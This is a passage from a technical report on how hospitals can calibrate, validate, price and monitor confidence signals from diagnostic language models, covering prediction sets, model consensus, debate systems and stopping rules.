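The first approach fails because coverage is not the chance that this particular set is right, and the second fails because the set can be wrong. The best estimate from the set alone would be the share of past patients with exactly the same set who turned out to have a clot. But with many possible diseases, few past patients would have that set, and a hospital that had calculated the share could show the doctor the probability instead.

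Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the third approach is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best possible worst case. The approach may suit a doctor who has to rule out a deadly disease, but it gives a clot the same weight whether its probability is 2% or 80%. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that sets can still be useful despite this objection, because people do not always make the best use of probabilities either. The two experiments show that sets can help people even when theory cannot determine how they should use them.

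### Explaining the doubt in words

None of these signals shows a doctor why a diagnosis is uncertain or what would settle it. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, ConfiDx, to provide this information. ConfiDx compares a patient's notes with the official criteria for a disease and lists any that are not met. In one example, the notes suggested acute liver failure but did not meet the criterion of no earlier cirrhosis. ConfiDx therefore flagged the possibility that the patient instead had cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened, which needs different treatment.

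The team tested ConfiDx with medical experts on 200 cases. The experts made a diagnosis, saw ConfiDx's response to it, and then gave their final answers. With its help, they were 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases and 26% better at explaining the uncertainty, but their diagnoses were hardly more accurate. The measure of uncertainty favoured ConfiDx because the team had created the uncertain cases by removing evidence that the diagnostic criteria require, and had trained ConfiDx on cases made the same way.

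ConfiDx's agreement with the experts was a good confidence signal. When ConfiDx agreed with an expert's first diagnosis, the expert was right in 148 of 158 cases (94%). When it disagreed, the expert was right in only 14 of 42 (33%). Rechecking those 42 cases would have covered 28 of the experts' 38 errors. Accuracy barely improved, possibly because a disagreement does not supply the right diagnosis and ConfiDx alone was less accurate than the experts.

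Doubt expressed in words can also disappear when another model rewrites the text, as *Possible or Definite?* shows. The test used 1,200 clinical documents, with wording that ranged from "no pneumonia" through "probable" and "possible" to "rule out pneumonia". When the three models kept a finding, they preserved its level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty raised the best result to 63%. About a third of the original findings were firm negatives, so these figures also cover findings that expressed no doubt.

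Poor comprehension does not fully explain the models' failure. When asked directly how certain a finding was, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 78% of the time. It had the most trouble with "possible" and "probable", a distinction that can affect whether a doctor orders another test. Rewriting for patients preserved certainty less well than summarising for doctors, although patients are less able to check the original evidence. A hospital that relies on a written warning should check that any later summary keeps it.

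### Which formats researchers have compared

Only a few of these studies compared formats. Folgado and colleagues compared sets with single answers, Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with fixed lists, and Jabbour and colleagues compared showing wrong predictions with hiding them. The other trials measured the effect of adding a signal or an AI system. None of the studies compared a calibrated probability with a prediction set, a traffic light with a percentage, or consensus with one model's confidence. They also didn't test whether it is better to hide a doubtful answer or to show it with a warning.

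Comparing the gains cannot answer these questions, because the studies used different tasks and measures. A gain of 7.6 points on a diagnostic reasoning score is not comparable with a gain of 3.7 points in recognising emotions. The clinicians also worked on prepared cases, without the time pressure and responsibility of treating a patient.

A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), will compare different ways of presenting a probability. UCSF plans to enroll 100 clinicians but has not started recruiting. Each clinician will read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the chance of five diagnoses before seeing the AI's output. In some cases they will see an ordinary predicted probability. In others, the system will combine its evidence with the clinician's estimate. For example, if the clinician starts at 20% and the AI's result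 is six times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the clinician sees 60%.

Half of the cases will also show a 95% confidence interval, and half will contain deliberately misleading predictions. The trial can test whether the interval or the combined estimate helps clinicians recover from bad advice. Combining the estimates could also make bad advice more persuasive, because clinicians would see a wrong prediction as an update of their own judgement.

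## What each method costs and how to validate it

A hospital that wants any of these confidence signals has to pay for model calls and for specialists to diagnose some of its past patients. The specialists are probably the larger expense. Bassett and colleagues collected 539 patient records but had their panels diagnose only 300, because time and money were limited. GPT-5 Mini, one of the ten models they tested, cost about $0.02 per patient and scored within 5% of the best model.

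| | Post-hoc calibration | Conformal prediction | Model consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | About 50 can be enough | At least 9 for a 90% target, about 1,000 recommended | None to count votes, but some to turn the vote share into a percentage |
| Access to log-scores | Only for rescaling option probabilities, not for correcting a stated percentage | Not needed if the model states probabilities or answers repeatedly | Not needed |
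| Model calls per question | 1 | 1 with probabilities, 20 to 50 in tests that used repeated samples | 3 for three separate answers, 9 with a discussion |
| Delay | One answer | One answer, if the samples run at the same time | The slowest model's answer, or five steps in a row with a discussion |
| Outside companies that receive the record | None or one | None or one | Up to three |
| After a model update | Rerun the labelled cases and refit | Rerun the labelled cases and choose a new cutoff | Rerun the labelled cases whenever any of the models changes |

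The 50 cases come from Ma and colleagues' test on school mathematics, and the 1,000 come from Angelopoulos and Bates. A hospital can reuse its labelled cases after a model update, because the correct diagnoses stay the same when the model's answers change.

The model that answers a question can also change without an update. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards send many flagged biology questions to a less capable model. A temperature fitted to Fable 5.2's answers may not suit the other model, so a hospital should record which model answered each question.

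With consensus, one of the votes may be missing. The Claude models in Bassett's study diagnosed only about 65% of the patients, mainly because they accepted at most 100 images per case. The hospital has to decide in advance whether two votes are enough and apply the same rule to its labelled cases.

### The price of one case

Take a patient record of 5,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so one call costs

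$$\frac{5{,}000 \times \$10 + 1{,}000 \times \$50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.10$$

Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20 from 1 December 2026.

| | One call | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| One call to each of the three | $0.22 | – |

Ten samples cost less if the company stores the record after the first call. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text and $1 per million to reuse it, which lowers the price of ten GPT-6 Astra samples to about $0.61, but the other nine calls have to wait until the record is stored. Asking one model from each of three companies once is still cheaper. Rerunning 1,000 labelled cases on all three models costs $220.

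The length of the answer affects the cost more than these discounts do. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, one call would cost $0.55. OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, would handle the original case for a tenth of a cent. All three companies charge about 10% more to process data in a chosen region. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days by default, although some customers can arrange for it to keep none.

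More model calls do not always give a better signal. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well several signals detected errors in their discussion system's final answers to English exam questions. Agreement among three complete runs of the discussion (27 calls) was not consistently better than agreement among the first votes of a single run (four calls). Agreement between one short answer from Qwen3-32B and one from Llama-3.3-70B took only two calls and had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70. Repeatedly asking one model for only the option letter was nearly useless, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.54 in their tests.

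### Scaling, pooling and building sets

The simplest way to combine the methods is to fit a temperature and then build prediction sets from the corrected probabilities. The coverage guarantee still holds if the hospital uses separate cases for the two steps. It does not apply to the corrected probabilities themselves, whose accuracy depends on how well the temperature was fitted.

A hospital can also average several models' probabilities, but it should fit the temperature after averaging, because the average of two calibrated models is not necessarily calibrated. For example, if half of a group of patients have pneumonia, one model might assign 50% to everyone, and another might assign 100% to those who have it and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 75% for patients with pneumonia and 25% for patients without it.

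Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, built prediction sets from an average of this kind. Their system works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each state a probability for every answer option.
2. They read a summary of one another's reasoning and state new probabilities, for four rounds in all. This takes 12 calls.
3. The system averages the three models' probabilities and applies split conformal prediction to the average, with a separate cutoff for each round.
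4. If the set contains one option, the system gives that answer. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. An empty set leads to a full review.

The main test used ten-option exam questions in eight subjects, including health. Half the questions in each subject were used for calibration and half for testing. Across these subjects and two other question collections, coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% in every round, with a target of 95%. The table shows what the prediction sets added when all three models agreed at the end of the debate. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

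| | All eight subjects | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 4,158 | 409 |
| Unanimous and right | 3,434 | 335 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 586 | 67 |
| Wrong unanimous answers with more than one option in the set | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Right unanimous answers with more than one option in the set | 31.9% | 69.3% |
| Error rate of all unanimous answers | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| Error rate of unanimous answers with no second option in the set | 4.3% | 7% |

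The prediction sets caught most of the errors on which the models agreed, but in health they would have required people to review 72% of the unanimous answers. The health sets averaged 4.13 options, and lowering the coverage target to 90% reduced that average to 1.38.

Most of the wrong unanimous answers could be caught without conformal prediction. A rule that sent every answer with an average probability below 95% to a person flagged 79.4% of them, along with 26.8% of the right unanimous answers, and needed no labelled cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the benefits of their method are the coverage guarantee and the list of candidates for the reviewer.

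The debate may not have been worth the extra calls either. Coverage was already close to the target in the first round, before any model had received the others' output. That round takes three calls, compared with 12 for the full debate. Debate shortened the lists in most subjects, notably physics, but in health they grew from 3.73 options to 4.13.

Coverage holds for a round that the hospital chooses in advance. It may not hold if the system stops at the first round in which the set has one option, because the system then has four chances to settle on a wrong answer. If each round misses the truth 5% of the time, at least one of the four rounds could miss it up to 20% of the time. A hospital could restore a 95% guarantee by setting a target of 98.75% for each round, but the sets would be larger. No version guarantees that one-option answers are right 95% of the time. In health, the one-option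 answers that the system reached before the last round were right 93.0% of the time.

### Consulting only when samples disagree

Another way to save money is to ask one model several times and consult others only if its answers differ. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that accepted an answer if at least four of five samples agreed, and otherwise had three copies of the same model discuss the question. On the English exam questions, 5% to 29% went to discussion, for an average of 5.5 to 7.6 calls per question. The method was 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate than discussing every question, but no more accurate than taking the most common answer from the five samples. On the Vietnamese questions, only the smallest model gained from the discussions, by two points.

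Sending the doubtful questions to a stronger model seems more promising, but that model has to be more accurate on those questions. Ding tested a cascade that used agreement among samples to choose between models, and it did worse than always using the mid-tier model. In his tests, the larger GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on the science questions, so passing questions to it could not help much. A cascade that relies on agreement also misses any mistake the first model makes consistently, because the samples agree and the question is never passed on.

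The coverage guarantee still holds if every calibration case goes through the same steps as a new patient, including the decision to consult. But it holds on average across cases with and without consultation, so a hospital that wants it to hold for each group needs a separate cutoff for each. Vote shares also need to be calibrated separately, since a share of 80% may correspond to different accuracy before and after consultation.

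### Dividing the labelled cases

Validation starts by dividing the labelled patients into separate groups for fitting, setting the cutoff and testing. With 1,000 patients, a hospital might use 100 to fit a temperature, 400 to choose the cutoff and 500 to test the result. Measured coverage near 90% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. All of a patient's records belong in the same group, because two admissions for the same illness are not independent evidence.

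The hospital has to choose the prompt, confidence signal, temperature and cutoff before it looks at the test results. If it changes any of them because the results were poor, it needs new test cases. It should also enroll eligible patients consecutively, as *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* did for a year at one hospital in Shenzhen. Bassett's team instead chose just over half of its sample because the models disagreed with the ward. Choosing cases this way helps to find mistakes but makes the error rates unrepresentative.

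### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

All these measures compare the model with a reference diagnosis, which can be wrong. For the table, we assume that the reference is wrong for a random 5% of patients and that the model never gives the same wrong diagnosis, either as its answer or in its prediction set.

| Measure | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85.5% |
| Coverage | 90% | 85.5% |
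| Gap between an average confidence of 90% and accuracy | 0 | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Error rate of unanimous answers | 1% | 6% |

The AUROC falls because nearly a third of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the model is as confident in them as in its other right answers. Fitting a correction to these labels would lower a confidence of 90% that was already correct.

Wrong reference diagnoses can affect prediction sets even more. With a 95% target, the cutoff allows the sets to miss the reference diagnosis in about 5% of calibration cases. If the model assigns probabilities near zero to the wrong reference diagnoses, those cases use up the whole allowance, and the sets have to include almost every disease.

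Errors in the reference can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the specialists make the same mistake as the model, or see its answer before they decide, its errors can count as correct. In the intensive-care study, the three specialists who set the reference diagnoses could not see the models' answers. Bassett's panels also reached their own diagnosis before they scored a model's.

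A hospital should have other specialists recheck some of the reference diagnoses, including some that the model agreed with. If they recheck only the disagreements, the model's measured accuracy can rise but not fall. When the answers are in free text, the hospital also has to check the judgments of whether two diagnoses match. Bassett's team had three language models make these judgments, adjusted the models' scores to match those of its panels, and had a separate panel rescore 30 answers.

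### What no errors in 300 cases means

A hospital might find no errors among 300 unanimous answers and conclude that unanimity is safe. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an error. The 3 approximates $-\ln 0.05$. For 300 unanimous cases without an error, the limit is about 1%, or ten wrong unanimous answers per 1,000. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 unanimous cases without an error.

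A good overall result proves little about any one disease. If the 300 cases include 30 heart attacks, all diagnosed correctly, then by the same rule the model could still be missing up to 10% of heart attacks. The hospital should report the number of cases and the upper limit on the miss rate for each dangerous disease and each site, along with the percentage correct.

### A second hospital and a silent trial

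Few researchers test a medical model outside the institutions that supplied its training data. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published from 2010 to 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned such a test, and 0.3% mentioned measuring or managing uncertainty. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed studies that described the test only in the main text. Of the 239 articles that mentioned such a test, 232 were from the last five years.

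Marconi and Cabitza propose passing a model if its performance stays stable on data from other hospitals, judged by a significance test or confidence intervals. They also want researchers to check calibration and the harm errors cause, and to count success on very different data as stronger evidence. A significance test alone is too easy to pass with a small sample. If a model is right for 88% of patients at the first hospital and for 40 of 50 (80%) at the second, the difference is not significant, but its accuracy at the second could be as low as 67%.

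The second hospital should first test whether the original temperature and cutoff work on its own cases. If they don't, it can refit both on some of those cases and test again on others.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system handles current patients but the staff do not see its answers. It can reveal problems that don't appear in finished records, such as late laboratory results, missing votes or an answer that arrives after the doctor has decided. The hospital should store each answer and its confidence at the time, then compare them with the diagnosis once it is known. A silent trial cannot show how doctors will react to the signal, so the hospital then needs a trial in which they see it.

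### What TRIPOD-LLM requires

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers who publish such results a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several items apply to confidence signals. Researchers have to report the form of the model's output, such as probabilities or free text, and the settings that affect how much repeated answers vary. They also have to report the model's version, the date they ran a closed model, the computing resources they used and any results from an updated model.

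One item covers how researchers determined probabilities and chose thresholds, but it applies only to classification and outcome forecasting. Gallifant and colleagues count multiple-choice questions as classification, so the item applies to multiple-choice exams. It may not apply when a model writes a diagnosis as free text.

None of the checklist items covers calibration, discrimination or coverage, so a team could complete the checklist without revealing that answers given 90% confidence were right 60% of the time. Researchers who test a confidence signal should also report its AUROC, its ECE with the number of bins, and the coverage and length of any prediction sets. They should also report how many answers the system would not have deferred and the error rate among them.

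### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

The hospital needs to keep checking the system even after it passes every test. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, TRIPOD-LLM's parent guideline, states, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the system.

For example, a hospital that tolerates a 1% error rate among unanimous answers could have specialists review 100 randomly chosen ones each month, and stop relying on unanimous answers if the specialists find four or more errors.

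| True error rate | Chance of stopping in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 74% |

At an error rate of 5%, the hospital has a 93% chance of stopping within two months. If the rate stays at 1%, it has about a 20% chance of stopping needlessly within a year. A lower limit would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms. Because a few wrong reference diagnoses could also trigger the rule, a second specialist should confirm each apparent error while the system stays off.

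Reviews take time, so the hospital should also watch for changes it can detect without knowing the correct diagnosis. It should check the system when the share of unanimous answers rises suddenly, when prediction sets become much larger or smaller, or when the model version changes. If the hospital stops using the signal, doctors no longer see it and every case gets the usual human review until the system passes a test on new cases.
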